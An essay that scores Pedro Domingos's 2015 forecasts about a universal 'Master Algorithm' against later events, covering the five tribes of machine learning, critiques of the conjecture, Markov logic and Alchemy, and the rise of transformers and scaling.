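# Pedro Domingos's "The Master Algorithm": its forecasts of a unified machine learning, scored

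## What Domingos claimed and forecast in 2015

*The Master Algorithm*, published in September 2015, is a popular book on machine learning by Pedro Domingos, a professor of computer science at the University of Washington. Most of it explains to lay readers how computers learn from data. In the rest, Domingos argues that a single learning algorithm, which nobody had yet invented, could discover any knowledge that data contain. He named it the Master Algorithm, expected it to grow out of five rival schools of research, and offered his own group's work as the closest thing to it so far. His forecasts can now be compared with eleven years of events, during which one of the five schools, neural networks, has come to dominate the field.

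A conventional program turns data into a result by following steps that a programmer wrote. A learning algorithm, or learner, takes in data and the desired results and produces a program that turns one into the other. Nobody can write down exactly how to read a scrawled zip code, but a learner with enough labeled examples will produce a program that does it. In a talk at Google in late 2015, Domingos split every learner into three parts. The representation is the language in which the learner represents what it has learned. The evaluation scores each candidate answer, and the optimization searches for the candidate with the best score.

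### Five tribes

Domingos sorts machine-learning researchers into five "tribes", each with a problem it handles better than the other tribes do and a general-purpose algorithm for handling it. His lecture slides, *Machine Learning and Intelligence*, match each tribe to its problem and algorithm as follows.

| Tribe | Problem | General-purpose algorithm | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolists | Learning knowledge whose pieces combine freely | Inverse deduction | From "Socrates is human" and "Socrates is mortal", infer "humans are mortal" |
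| Connectionists | Credit assignment: finding which connections caused an error | Backpropagation | A network scores a cat photo 0.2 instead of 1; adjust each weight so that the score rises |
| Evolutionaries | Discovering structure | Genetic programming | Swap parts between formulas and keep the fittest, until one gives the length of a planet's year |
| Bayesians | Uncertainty | Probabilistic inference | "FREE" in capitals makes an email more likely to be spam; a friend's name makes it less likely |
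| Analogizers | Similarity | Kernel machines | Guess the border between two countries from the positions of their cities |

Inverse deduction reverses deduction, much as subtraction reverses addition. Instead of combining a fact and a rule to reach a conclusion, it starts from the fact and the conclusion and looks for the missing rule. A real system would use examples of many people besides Socrates and write its rules in a formal logic. It could then chain the rules to answer questions that nobody posed during training. In 2015, Domingos thought only the symbolists could do this.

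Connectionists build networks of simple artificial neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up and fires if the sum passes a threshold. When the final output is wrong, it is hard to know which of the many weights to change. Backpropagation computes how the error would change with each weight in the last layer (the derivative of the error), turns that into an error signal for the layer before, and repeats the step back to the input. Every weight then moves a little in the direction that shrinks the error. The network's layout stays fixed throughout, a limitation evolutionaries aim to overcome. In genetic programming, each candidate is a whole program, represented as a tree of operations. The fitter programs become parents and swap random branches to produce offspring, which compete in turn. Domingos says this method could find formulas such as Kepler's law that a planet's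 year is a constant times the square root of the cube of its distance from the sun.

For Bayesians, learning means revising probabilities. If *h* is a hypothesis and *D* the data, Bayes' theorem gives

P(*h* | *D*) = P(*D* | *h*) × P(*h*) / P(*D*).

The prior, P(*h*), is the probability of the hypothesis before seeing the data, and P(*D* | *h*) is the probability of the data if the hypothesis is true. Analogizers can do without an explicit hypothesis. Their simplest method, nearest-neighbor, gives a new case the label of the most similar stored case. A kernel machine keeps only the stored cases that determine the border between classes, and draws the border as far from them as it can. Domingos concedes that analogizers are the least cohesive tribe and that some might object to the name.

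He also told his Google audience that each of the five algorithms comes with a mathematical proof that it can learn anything, given enough data. This weakens the case for merging them more than he acknowledged. If each algorithm is already universal, the reason to combine them is efficiency, since each needs far too much data or computation for the problems that suit it badly. That reason becomes weaker whenever data and computers get cheap enough for one tribe to make progress without the others.

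### The conjecture and the case for it

Domingos states his central hypothesis on page 26: one "universal learning algorithm" could extract from data everything that people have ever known or will know. Bjork (2016), in *Book Reviews*, also quotes page 25, where Domingos calls the Master Algorithm "the last thing we'll ever have to invent" because it would go on to invent the rest. Domingos described the standard more concretely in an interview with National Geographic. *How Artificial Intelligence Will Revolutionize Our Lives* (Worrall, 2015) reports that the algorithm would find Newton's law of gravity in data about planets and inclined planes, find the double helix in crystallography data, and learn to diagnose and cure cancer from a vast database of patient records.

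Domingos supports the conjecture with arguments from several sciences. The argument from neuroscience is that the cortex, the brain's outer layer, has much the same structure throughout, so perhaps it learns to see, hear and speak by a single procedure. Experiments in ferrets lend this some support. When researchers routed signals from the eyes to the part of the cortex that normally handles sound, that part learned to process sight. However, specialized regions sit in mostly the same places from one person to the next, and even across species, which suggests that part of the cortex's organization is inborn.

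Domingos's second natural example of a universal learner is evolution. He thinks it may be an even greater learner than the brain, because it produced the brain and every living body. It works by variation and selection, a procedure simple enough to run on a computer. But evolution had billions of years and trials across a whole planet, so while it is good evidence that a slow universal learner can exist, it is poor evidence that a usable one can.

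The argument from computer science concerns NP-complete problems, such as scheduling or packing, whose solutions are quick to check but, as far as anyone knew in 2015, slow to find in the worst case. Each can be translated efficiently into any other. The standard example is satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether a logical formula's variables can be set to true or false so that the whole formula is true. A fast method for satisfiability would therefore give a fast method for thousands of seemingly unrelated problems. Domingos reasons that learning problems may share a common core in the same way, and that an algorithm able to learn to solve satisfiability would have a good claim to be the Master Algorithm.

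His most practical evidence is that a single learner can already do very different jobs. Naïve Bayes, which fits in one short equation, both diagnoses diseases and filters spam, and nearest-neighbor has been used to read handwriting, control robot hands and recommend films. In Fast Forward Labs' *Interview with Pedro Domingos* (2015), he also compared the Master Algorithm to Alan Turing's universal machine. Before Turing's machine, he said, nobody imagined that one device could do two totally different jobs. He said the computer turned out to be a universal machine for deduction, and the Master Algorithm would be one for induction.

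### Six forecasts

Domingos gave several interviews in the weeks around publication and was often blunter in them than in the book, notably in *Why the Future of Machine Learning Is a Master Algorithm*, Patel's interview with him for the magazine Inverse. The book and the interviews together contain six claims definite enough to list.

| Forecast | Where and when | How sure he sounded |
|---|---|---|
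| A universal learner can exist | Book, September 2015; Patel, around publication | Convinced, but only trying will tell |
| It needs ideas from all five tribes | Book, September 2015; Google talk, late 2015 | Firm |
| It will "happen in our lifetime", probably through someone outside professional machine learning | Worrall, 7 October 2015 | A "gut feeling" |
| Backpropagation alone will not be it | Patel, around publication; Fast Forward Labs, 29 October 2015 | Fairly firm |
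| "Deep analogy" may dominate a future decade | Book, chapter 7, September 2015 | "Perhaps" |
| Markov logic is the closest attempt so far | Book, prologue and chapter 9, September 2015 | Stated as fact |

The date is the least firm of these. In the same answer, Domingos said that somebody could find the algorithm tomorrow or that it could take hundreds of years, so "in our lifetime" is little more than a leaning. He hoped an outsider would find it because professionals think along the lines of their own tribe, and he said he would love to see a 20-year-old student read the book and have the missing idea.

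Domingos's doubts about backpropagation were based partly on history. He told Fast Forward Labs that neural networks had had two heydays, one in the 1950s and 1960s and another in the 1980s, while other schools made progress on other problems. He acknowledged the opposing view that deep learning had solved vision and speech, and that the job would be done once it solved language. He told Patel that he did not believe any tribe's algorithm was the Master Algorithm by itself.

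Deep analogy is the most original item on the list and the one Domingos commits to least. "Perhaps in a future decade, machine learning will be dominated by deep analogy," he writes. He means a single algorithm that combines the efficiency of nearest-neighbor, the mathematics of kernel machines and the flexibility of full analogical reasoning. When he wrote this, kernel machines had only recently lost their lead to deep learning. He jokes that he has given away one of his secret research projects.

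Domingos's claim for Markov logic, which attaches numerical weights to logical rules, is a judgment about 2015 rather than a forecast. He writes that the solution he assembles is "not yet the Master Algorithm", though closer than anyone else's. The only forward-looking part is his hope that it will be a good launch pad for the reader's imagination. In passages that Bjork quotes, he acknowledges that the software, called Alchemy, did not yet scale to truly big data and that anyone without a doctorate in machine learning would find it hard to use.

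One of Domingos's remarks fits poorly with the second forecast. Three weeks after telling Worrall that a Master Algorithm would have to combine ideas from the existing paradigms, he told Fast Forward Labs that the grand unifying theory would not be "cobbled together from previous schools" and would come from ideas people had not had yet. The two statements conflict if taken literally, but his Google talk offers a way to reconcile them. He said there that even after a successful merger of the five paradigms "there are still major ideas missing", so the merger would be necessary but not sufficient. That position is coherent, but it makes the forecast harder to test, because he could claim to be right whether or not a universal learner looked like a merger.

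Domingos loosened his forecast further when an audience member asked about TensorFlow, Google's newly released deep learning software. He answered that a universal system must cover all five paradigms, but that one way to get there is to start from a single paradigm, "let's say deep learning", and absorb the others one after another. By that standard, a neural network that had absorbed the strengths of the other four paradigms would confirm his forecast. The merger he outlined in the same talk was less complete than the forecast requires, because it included nothing from the analogizers. It used logic and probability for representation, Bayesian probability or the user's own goals for evaluation, and genetic programming and backpropagation for optimization.

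### Can a universal learner exist?

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, reviewed the book for SIAM News in *Machine Learning and the Prospect of a Master Algorithm* (2015). He praised the chapters on the five tribes but called the arguments for the conjecture incoherent. He objected that words such as "single", "universal" and "data" change meaning from one argument to the next. The argument from the cortex depends on one uniform procedure, but in chapter 9 Domingos is willing to count as a master algorithm a system that runs several very different algorithms and combines their votes. If anything, a uniform cortex is evidence against such a system.

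A program is one program however many subroutines it calls, but by that standard anyone could combine every known learner, add a vote, and claim to have built the Master Algorithm. The meaning of "data" is also unclear. Domingos told Fast Forward Labs that the Master Algorithm should have two inputs, data and existing knowledge, which is a weaker claim than deriving all knowledge from data. Davis's charge holds, and the conjecture needs stricter wording before anyone can score it. A fair version is that the same learning procedure, without engineers redesigning it, succeeds across unrelated fields when only the data and any stated background knowledge change.

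Davis also used the NP-complete argument against Domingos. All NP-complete problems reduce to satisfiability, yet computer scientists have written probably tens of thousands of algorithms for particular ones, because the best method depends on the details. Domingos has a better answer to this objection. Engineers translate hardware checking and planning problems into satisfiability and run a general solver on them, which often works well, so a general method can be worth having even where specialized ones are faster.

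Lance Fortnow, who studies how much computation problems require, raised a deeper difficulty in *The Master Algorithm* (2016), a post on the blog Computational Complexity. He pointed out that all the tribes' models can be written as circuits, which are networks of simple logical operations. A Master Algorithm would then have to find the smallest circuit that scores well on the data. An efficient algorithm could do this if P = NP, meaning that every problem with quickly checkable solutions is also quick to solve. Most theorists believe that P and NP differ. Even without a proof either way, a fast method for minimizing circuits would break modern cryptography. A good cipher's output looks random although a small circuit generates it, and the method would find that circuit.

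The first reader to comment on Fortnow's post replied that the algorithm only has to work on real data, not in the worst case or even the average case. Domingos made the same argument at Google when someone asked about such problems. He said that nobody can solve the hardest instances efficiently, but many instances are not the hardest. This is a convincing defense of a practical learner, since a learner that finds a good circuit is useful even if a smaller one exists. But it is incompatible with his claim that one algorithm can learn all knowledge from data. A cipher's key is a piece of knowledge, and enough intercepted messages can determine it completely, but if modern cryptography is sound, no efficient learner will recover it from them.

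The no-free-lunch theorem appears to rule out universal learners altogether, and Domingos explains it in the book himself. Suppose a learner must answer yes or no about cases it has never met. For any possible world, imagine an "antiworld" that agrees with it on every training example and has the opposite answer everywhere else. The learner receives the same training data in both, so it makes the same predictions in both. If it is right on a fraction *a* of the new cases in the world, it is right on 1 − *a* of them in the antiworld, and the average is

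(*a* + (1 − *a*)) / 2 = 1/2.

Every possible world has such a partner, so over all of them every learner does exactly as well as a coin toss.

The theorem's arithmetic is sound, but it counts every conceivable world equally, and in nearly all of those worlds the past has no bearing on the future. Real data, however, have regularities. The theorem does establish that a learner needs some preconceived notions of the world before it can learn anything, as Collins (2017) notes in *Pedro Domingos’s The Master Algorithm*. A universal learner therefore needs assumptions loose enough to fit any plausible world.

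Such a set of assumptions has existed on paper since 1960, when Ray Solomonoff proposed weighing every possible computer program that could have produced the data, with shorter programs counting for more. A program of *L* bits gets a weight of roughly 2<sup>−*L*</sup>. According to *A General System for Machine Learning*, this "universal" distribution predicts almost as well as any prior that a computer could calculate. But no computer can calculate the universal distribution itself, so an ideal universal learner can be defined mathematically but never run. In 2015 it was still uncertain how close a machine with finite memory and time could come to this ideal on the kinds of data that people care about, and neither the theorem nor Fortnow's objection settles that.

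### Terms for the scoring

Five verdicts are enough for the six forecasts:

- **Borne out:** events up to December 2026 match the forecast as Domingos worded it.
- **Partly borne out:** one part came true and another did not, or the forecast holds only on a weaker reading that his own words of 2015 allow.
- **Not borne out:** events contradict the forecast.
- **Open:** the time he allowed has not run out and the evidence does not decide the matter.
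- **Too vague to score:** two people could agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether the forecast came true.

A forecast hedged with "perhaps" gets less credit if right and less blame if wrong, but its verdict stays the same. The deadline "in our lifetime" will not have passed by 2026, so the worst verdict the date can receive is "open".

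## Markov logic and Alchemy, from 2006 to 2019

Markov logic was nine years old when *The Master Algorithm* came out. *Markov logic networks* (Richardson and Domingos, 2006) set out the method in full, and Domingos's group built an open-source program, Alchemy, to learn and reason with it. The blogger Daniel Takeshi, reviewing the book in 2016, complained that its account of a master algorithm relied almost entirely on Domingos's own "decade-old research". The method's age makes it easier to score the claim that Markov logic was the closest attempt so far, because there was plenty of time to find out what it could do.

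### Why logic and probability were hard to join

First-order logic is a formal language for statements such as "for every *x*, if *x* smokes, then *x* gets cancer". One such statement covers any number of people, but a single smoker without cancer makes it false. Contradictions are a worse problem, because every statement follows logically from a contradiction. Someone who writes down a few hundred plausible rules will almost certainly include some that conflict.

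Probabilistic models have the opposite weakness. A Markov network is a graph that links variables that directly influence each other and assigns a probability to every combination of their values. It handles exceptions and noise well, but its list of variables is fixed, so an engineer who has built a network for the friendships of ten people has to build another for eleven.

Researchers had tried to combine logic and probability since at least 1986. According to Richardson and Domingos, most systems of their day added probability only to restricted parts of logic, such as the simple if-then rules behind the programming language Prolog. One approach from 2002 attached probabilities to first-order formulas in general, but it made a world with one exception to a rule as improbable as a world with many exceptions.

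### Rules with weights

In Markov logic, each exception makes a world less probable without making it impossible. A Markov logic network is a set of logical formulas, each with a number called its weight. The user also lists the individuals, say Anna and Bob. Putting their names in place of the variables turns each formula into instances, such as "if Anna smokes, then Anna gets cancer". A possible world *x* makes every basic fact about these individuals either true or false, and its probability is

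P(*x*) = (1/*Z*) exp(Σ *w<sub>i</sub>* *n<sub>i</sub>*(*x*)).

Here *w<sub>i</sub>* is the weight of formula *i*, and *n<sub>i</sub>*(*x*) is the number of its true instances in world *x*. The constant *Z* is the sum of the exponential term over all possible worlds, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each additional true instance of a formula multiplies a world's score by e to the power of the formula's weight.

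A small example has one rule, "smokers get cancer", with weight 1.5, and one person, Anna. She either smokes or doesn't, and either has cancer or doesn't, so there are four possible worlds. In logic an if-then statement is true whenever its "if" part is false, so the only world that breaks the rule is the one where Anna smokes and doesn't have cancer.

| World | True instances of the rule | Score | Probability |
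|---|---|---|---|
| Anna smokes and has cancer | 1 | e<sup>1.5</sup> ≈ 4.48 | 0.31 |
| Anna smokes and has no cancer | 0 | e<sup>0</sup> = 1 | 0.07 |
| Anna does not smoke and has cancer | 1 | e<sup>1.5</sup> ≈ 4.48 | 0.31 |
| Anna does not smoke and has no cancer | 1 | e<sup>1.5</sup> ≈ 4.48 | 0.31 |

If Anna smokes, only the first two worlds remain, and the probability that she has cancer is 4.48/5.48 ≈ 0.82. For any weight *w*, the same calculation gives 1/(1 + e<sup>−*w*</sup>). A weight of 0 yields 0.5, so the rule has no effect. A weight of 5 yields 0.993, and as the weight grows without limit, the probability approaches 1, the answer in ordinary logic. Richardson and Domingos prove this for any consistent set of formulas. When all the weights are equal and go to infinity, the probability of any world that breaks a formula approaches 0, and the remaining worlds become equally likely.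 A statement then follows from the formulas exactly when its probability approaches 1.

Weights are harder to interpret than the example suggests. The table also implies that Anna smokes with probability 0.38, although the model was given no information about how common smoking is. The rule lowers this probability because non-smokers cannot break it. Richardson and Domingos compensate by adding "*x* smokes" as a formula with its own weight, which roughly captures how common smoking is. However, when several formulas involve the same facts, no single weight corresponds to a single probability.

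Markov logic can represent any probability distribution over variables with finitely many values. But the proof uses one formula for every possible state, which means 2<sup>*n*</sup> formulas for *n* yes-or-no variables, so a representation this general may still be infeasible to learn.

### The university department

Richardson and Domingos tested the method on their own department at the University of Washington. They collected data from its website and a bibliographic database, covering 2,707 items such as people, courses and publications. The resulting database contained 3,380 of about 4.1 million possible facts. Four volunteers from the department, who had not seen the data, wrote a total of 96 rules about academic life, including "each student has at most one advisor" and "if a student is an author of a paper, so is her advisor".

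The task was to predict who advised whom. The researchers divided the data into five research areas, trained on four and tested on the fifth, rotating through all five. The system was given all the other relations, except in a harder version where it was not told who was a student and who was a professor.

The researchers compared Markov logic with pure logic, a naïve Bayes classifier and a program that learns Bayesian networks. The volunteers' rules contradicted one another, so the pure-logic version used only the worlds that satisfied the most rule instances. The researchers also ran CLAUDIEN, a symbolist program that induces rules from data, and tried its rules alone and with the volunteers' rules. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve for the main systems. Precision is the share of predicted pairs that are correct, and recall is the share of real pairs that the system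 finds. A perfect system would score 1.

| System | All other relations known | Students and professors unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Markov logic, volunteers' rules | 0.215 | 0.224 |
| Markov logic, volunteers' and induced rules | 0.152 | 0.203 |
| Markov logic, induced rules only | 0.035 | 0.032 |
| Pure logic, volunteers' rules | 0.059 | 0.048 |
| Pure logic, volunteers' rules plus CLAUDIEN's refinements | 0.084 | 0.044 |
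| Naïve Bayes | 0.054 | 0.044 |
| Bayesian network | 0.015 | 0.015 |

The best Markov logic system scored about 2.6 times as high as the best rival in the easier version and 4.7 times as high in the harder one. All the scores are low, partly because the database was very incomplete. The researchers also measured how much probability each system gave to the correct answers, but that measure is not very informative here because almost no pair of people is an advisor and a student. A system with an area of 0.003 tied with the winner on it.

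Richardson and Domingos conclude that Markov logic networks are "clearly more accurate than the alternatives". That is true of their best network, but the advantage depended on the rules used. With the volunteers' rules plus CLAUDIEN's refinements, Markov logic scored 0.011 in the easier version, while pure logic scored 0.084 with the same rules. With induced rules alone, Markov logic again scored lower, at 0.035 against 0.048. The good results came from rules that people had written, with data supplying only the weights. The experiment is decent evidence for combining human knowledge with data, at least in one small department, but poor evidence that a machine could derive the knowledge itself.

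### The synthesis in chapter 9

In the abstract of his conference talk *The Five Tribes of Machine Learning*, Domingos (2015) singled out Markov logic in describing his own work toward merging the five tribes. Chapter 9 of the book describes the combination. Notes from a study group on the book, run by the Chinese technology site 机器之心, summarize it as Markov logic networks for representation, posterior probability for evaluation, and genetic search and gradient descent for optimization. Genetic search swaps branches between formulas to create new ones, and gradient descent adjusts their weights in small steps.

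The symbolists and the Bayesians contribute most. The representation combines logic with graphical models, and the score comes from the Bayesians. But genetic search replaces inverse deduction, the symbolists' general-purpose algorithm, for finding rules.

Markov logic takes less from the connectionists than it appears to. At Google, Domingos said that backpropagation could learn the weights along a long chain of reasoning. But a basic Markov logic network has only one layer of weights. The learning algorithm adjusts each weight by comparing the number of true instances of its formula in the data with the number expected under the current model. The network has no hidden layers to pass an error back through, so it cannot learn its own intermediate features, which is much of the reason to use a deep network. An extension called recursive random fields adds layers by nesting one Markov logic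 network inside another.

Genetic search seems to have been more of a plan than a working part. The 2006 experiment used CLAUDIEN to find formulas. *Unifying Logical and Statistical AI with Markov Logic* (Domingos and Lowd, 2019) reviews many ways to find them, including beam search, random walks and gradient boosting, but not genetic programming. According to the study group's notes, hill climbing, which keeps making small changes that raise the score, could easily replace genetic search. If so, the synthesis would work about as well without the evolutionaries.

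The analogizers are missing from this synthesis, as they were in the Google talk. When Domingos compares the tribes in the chapter, he credits the analogizers with support vectors, margins and constrained optimization, none of which appears in the result. The best argument for counting them as included is that Markov logic can express similarity, as in the rule "friends have similar smoking habits", and that researchers have adapted a margin-based method to learn its weights. But a person still has to define what counts as similar. Domingos had told his Google audience that only analogizers could generalize from one or two examples, as Niels Bohr did when he modeled the atom on the solar system. Nothing in the synthesis does this. The synthesis mainly merges two tribes and adds a training method from the connectionists.

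### Why it did not scale

Domingos chose the name Alchemy as a reminder that machine learning was still closer to alchemy than to chemistry. According to The Daily Beast's *The Search for the God Algorithm*, the program had learned more than a million patterns from the Web, including that planets orbit stars. But Domingos admits in the book that it "does not yet scale to truly big data" and is hard to use without a doctorate in machine learning. BigDATAwire (2018) called explaining the use of the underlying mathematics in data management "arguably above the paygrade" of the publication, and turned to Domingos for a plain-English version.

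The scaling problem starts with the number of instances. The rule "friends of friends are friends" has three variables, one for each person, so with 1,000 people it has 1,000 × 1,000 × 1,000 instances, or one billion. Doubling the number of people multiplies that by eight. These instances involve a million possible friendships, each of which can be true or false, so there are 2<sup>1,000,000</sup> possible worlds, and *Z* is a sum over all of them.

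Computing *Z* exactly is #P-complete, meaning it is as hard as counting every solution to a satisfiability problem, and even finding one can be hard. From the start, Richardson and Domingos estimated probabilities by sampling instead. Their program starts from one world, repeatedly picks a new value for one fact based on the facts related to it, and counts how often the statement in question is true. Predicting the advisors in one research area took between 1.6 and 24.4 minutes in the easier version of the task, on computers of the time.

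Learning was much slower, because each adjustment of the weights requires a new estimate of the expected number of true instances under the model. After 24 hours and about two million sampling steps per run, the estimates had not settled. Richardson and Domingos calculated that full training would take between 20 and 400 days. They switched to pseudo-likelihood, an approximation that scores each fact by how well it can be predicted from the known facts around it. This cut training to 16 minutes, but Domingos and Lowd warn that the resulting weights can perform poorly when a question needs a long chain of inference. This is a serious drawback, since chaining rules together was a main reason for using logic.

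### Attempted remedies

Lifted inference tries to avoid listing the instances. Suppose the only rule is "smokers get cancer", and there are 1,000 people about whom nothing else is known. There are 2<sup>2,000</sup> possible worlds, but everyone is alike and nobody affects anyone else, so

*Z* = (3e<sup>1.5</sup> + 1)<sup>1,000</sup>.

The expression in brackets is the total score of Anna's four worlds, and the exponent is the number of people. A lifted algorithm looks for symmetries like this in more complicated sets of rules. In favorable cases, according to Domingos and Lowd, reasoning about millions of individuals takes no longer than reasoning about hundreds. However, facts about particular people, which make up most of a real database, often remove this advantage because the algorithm can no longer treat those people as interchangeable.

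Tuffy, another program for Markov logic, kept track of instances in a relational database. It handled larger problems than Alchemy but offered fewer algorithms. It became the basis of DeepDive, a system for extracting information from text. A database makes many instances easier to manage, but doubling the number of people still multiplies the instances of a three-variable rule by eight.

Other researchers restricted the models so that *Z* would be easy to compute. Sum-product networks, which Hoifung Poon and Domingos introduced in 2011, consist of layers of additions and multiplications arranged so that a single pass gives *Z* exactly. Tractable Markov logic applies a similar idea to rules. The user describes the world as a hierarchy of classes and parts, where dividing a class into subclasses corresponds to a sum and dividing an object into parts corresponds to a product. The time needed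 for inference therefore grows only in proportion to the size of the description. However, the user's knowledge must fit such a hierarchy, which is easy for a car made of parts but not for a social network in which anyone may befriend anyone else.

Some applications reached a large scale by using algorithms designed for one job. One system used Markov logic to define its model and a specialized clustering method to learn it. Within a few hours, it grouped millions of facts from text into thousands of clusters of related concepts. That is good engineering, but a universal learner should not need a new algorithm for each large problem.

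### The 2019 review and afterward

In *Communications of the ACM* in July 2019, Domingos and his former student Daniel Lowd called Markov logic the most widely used approach to unifying logical and statistical AI, and listed applications in robotics, biology and language understanding. They also wrote that many deep architectures are instances of Markov logic. Markov logic can express Markov networks, which include Boltzmann machines, an early kind of neural network. Being able to represent a deep network does not mean that Alchemy could train it as well as software built for the purpose.

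Domingos and Lowd acknowledged that deep learning had become competitive or dominant on a growing number of problems. They thought Markov logic's advantage was its ability to use background knowledge, sometimes well enough to compete without any training data. They named more efficient inference as one of the most important directions for future research. The 2006 article had said much the same about lifted inference. They also advised newcomers to start with a simple model and a small amount of data. This is sensible advice for a specialist tool, but it shows how far Markov logic still was from a general-purpose learner.

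Theorists continued to study Markov logic. *Scaling the weight parameters in Markov logic networks and relational logistic regression* (2021) describes Markov logic networks as "highly influential" in research that combines relational logic with probability. *Lifted Inference with Linear Order Axiom* (2022) calls them a popular model and treats inference in them as a counting problem, in which an algorithm adds up the weights of all the worlds that satisfy a formula.

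The software shows less recent activity. Alchemy's *Tutorial Materials* list the 2019 review, two tutorials from 2007 and a textbook from 2009 for newcomers. It is unclear whether anyone still maintained Alchemy in 2025 or 2026, and any remaining use of Markov logic by then was probably mostly academic. Domingos had moved on to a new language, tensor logic, by 2025.

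## Deep learning pulls ahead, 2015 to 2022

In 1995 Larry Jackel, who ran a research department at Bell Labs, bet his colleague Vladimir Vapnik a fancy dinner that by 2000 researchers would understand neural networks as well as they understood support vector machines, the kernel machines Vapnik had developed there. Vapnik bet in return that nobody would use neural networks by 2005. Both men lost, and only Yann LeCun, their witness, got a free dinner. Domingos tells the story in chapter 7 of his book.

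Vapnik had good reasons for his bet. His machines had matched Bell Labs' neural networks at reading handwritten digits with almost no adjustment, although the connectionists had spent years refining theirs. LeCun recalled on Tom Mitchell's podcast *Machine Learning* that kernel machines and Bayesian networks pushed neural networks out of the center of the field and made them a "topic of mockery", largely because neural networks had a less satisfactory theory. That changed in 2012, when a network from Geoffrey Hinton's group in Toronto won the ImageNet contest for recognizing images. LeCun says, no doubt with some exaggeration, that the main computer vision conference rejected every paper that used neural networks in 2012, and that by 2014 it accepted only papers that used them.

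Jackel's bet was about whether people would understand neural networks, and Vapnik's was about whether people would use them. By 2022 they were clearly useful, but Domingos and others were still arguing about what the networks did.

### Attention

In 2015 the usual neural network for language read a sentence one word at a time and carried forward a summary of what it had read. *Attention Is All You Need*, a 2017 paper by Google researchers, replaced this design with the transformer. The transformer's central operation, attention, lets each word draw information directly from the other words, in proportion to their relevance.

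The network represents each word as a list of numbers and computes three more lists from it, called the query, the key and the value. To score how relevant one word is to another, it multiplies the key of the first by the query of the second, entry by entry, and adds up the results. For example, when the network processes "it" in "the cup fell because it was wet", the scores for "cup", "fell" and "because" might be 2, 1 and 0. The network then raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, which gives weights that add up to 1.

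| Word | Score | e to the power of the score | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cup | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 | 10 |
| fell | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 | 20 |
| because | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 | 30 |

The output is the weighted average of the values, here 0.67 × 10 + 0.24 × 20 + 0.09 × 30 ≈ 14.2. In a real transformer, each value is a long list of numbers, and the network averages every entry this way. Each layer performs many of these comparisons in parallel and passes the results through ordinary artificial neurons. Backpropagation trains the whole network, including the weights that produce the queries, keys and values. During training, the network can process all the words of a text at once, which suits graphics chips.

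In LeCun and Manyika (2026), *Learning Abstractions*, LeCun describes the transformer as a stack of associative memories that compare inputs with each other. The transformer's attention calculation is close to one of the analogizers' oldest methods. Domingos explains in chapter 7 how to predict a person's rating of a film by averaging other people's ratings, giving more weight to those with similar tastes. Attention does much the same with words in place of people. However, the network learns its own measure of similarity and compares parts of the current input rather than stored training examples.

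### Scaling

In January 2020, researchers at OpenAI reported how a transformer's errors shrink as it grows. They measured the loss, which is lower when the model gives more probability to the word that actually comes next. With enough data and computation, the loss followed a power law in the number of weights, *N*:

loss ∝ *N*<sup>−0.076</sup>.

Doubling the number of weights cut the loss by about 5%, and halving the loss would take roughly 9,000 times as many weights if the trend continued. Similar trends held for data and computation, some of them spanning more than seven orders of magnitude. The exact shape of the network made little difference within a wide range. Because the gains were predictable, a laboratory could estimate how much a larger model would improve before paying for it.

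The OpenAI researchers had advised using most of any extra computation to train larger models. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind found that the amount of training data should grow as fast as model size. Their Chinchilla model, with 70 billion weights, outperformed an earlier DeepMind model four times its size because they had trained it on far more text.

GPT-3, which OpenAI described in May 2020, had nearly the same design as its predecessor GPT-2 but over 100 times as many weights, 175 billion in all. Its most surprising ability was to learn from examples in its prompt, the text that a user gives it. If a user wrote a few English words with their French translations and then another English word, GPT-3 could translate that word without any change to its weights. When adding three-digit numbers, it got about 34% right with no examples and about 80% with several. With five-digit numbers it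 got only about 9% right even with examples, so it had not learned addition the way a child does.

The same design soon worked on images. In 2020 a Google team cut pictures into squares 16 pixels wide and fed them to a transformer as if each square were a word. When trained on about a million images, it did slightly worse than comparable convolutional networks, whose design assumes that an object looks the same wherever it appears. When trained on 300 million, it matched or beat them, because the extra data made up for the knowledge that engineers used to build in.

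DeepMind had to change more for proteins. AlphaFold 2, which predicts a protein's shape from its sequence of amino acids, won an international contest in 2020 with a median error of about one ångström, roughly the width of an atom. It used attention to compare related proteins and pairs of amino acids, but DeepMind also added parts that enforced geometric consistency. LeCun points out that successful protein models are specialized. The move from text to images is therefore good evidence for a learner that works across unrelated fields without redesign, with the move to proteins providing weaker evidence.

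### Domingos's forecasts after the book

Domingos kept making forecasts during this period, usually arguing that better algorithms would matter more than larger machines. In June 2018 he said that current algorithms could not generalize far from their data (Zicari, 2018, *On Artificial Intelligence, Machine Learning, and Deep Learning. Interview with Pedro Domingos*). A robot might learn to pick up a bottle in a hundred trials but would have to start over with a cup. To fix this, he proposed symmetry-based learning, in which a machine learns which changes leave a thing essentially the same, such as turning a cup around or replacing a word with a synonym. By combining many such changes, the machine could recognize cases that look nothing like its training data.

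That August, in an interview with the software company Splunk (2018), he called algorithms "the main limiting factor", ahead of data and computing power. He also predicted that in five years most algorithms would still be recognizably the same and take the same kind of work to apply. The prediction was partly right. In August 2023 the leading models were still neural networks trained by backpropagation, and most were transformers, which were already a year old when he spoke. But the work of applying them had changed a lot, because a user could often write a few examples in a prompt instead of collecting data and training a model.

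His two statements are also hard to reconcile in hindsight. If the algorithms stayed much the same while the results improved enormously, something else must have been limiting the results. Algorithms did matter, since the transformer was an advance in design, but the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-3 came mainly from a larger model and more data, which Domingos had ranked below algorithms.

Domingos's boldest forecast appeared in MIT Technology Review in January 2019. Hao (2019), in *We analyzed 16,625 papers to figure out where AI is headed next*, counted words in the abstracts of AI papers from 1993 to 2018. Terms such as "logic" and "rule" had become less common, while "data" and "network" had become more common. Hao also described a longer history in which a different technique dominated each decade, ending with support vector machines in the 2000s and neural networks in the 2010s. "The 2020s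 should be no different, says Domingos," Hao wrote, so the era of deep learning "may soon come to an end".

The words are Hao's paraphrase, and it is unclear how much of the hedging came from Domingos. The article's subheading originally described the era as "coming to an end", but a 2022 copy has "may come to an end". Domingos did not name a successor, telling Hao, "If you answer that question, I want to patent the answer."

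This forecast has not held up. Neural networks still dominated the field in December 2026, so even if another approach suddenly replaced them, it would lead for only the last three years of the decade. The historical argument was weak from the start because it rests on only six decades, and one tribe led for two of them in a row. Hao's list has symbolic approaches in the 1970s and knowledge-based systems in the 1980s, but knowledge-based systems are also symbolic, since they store knowledge as rules.

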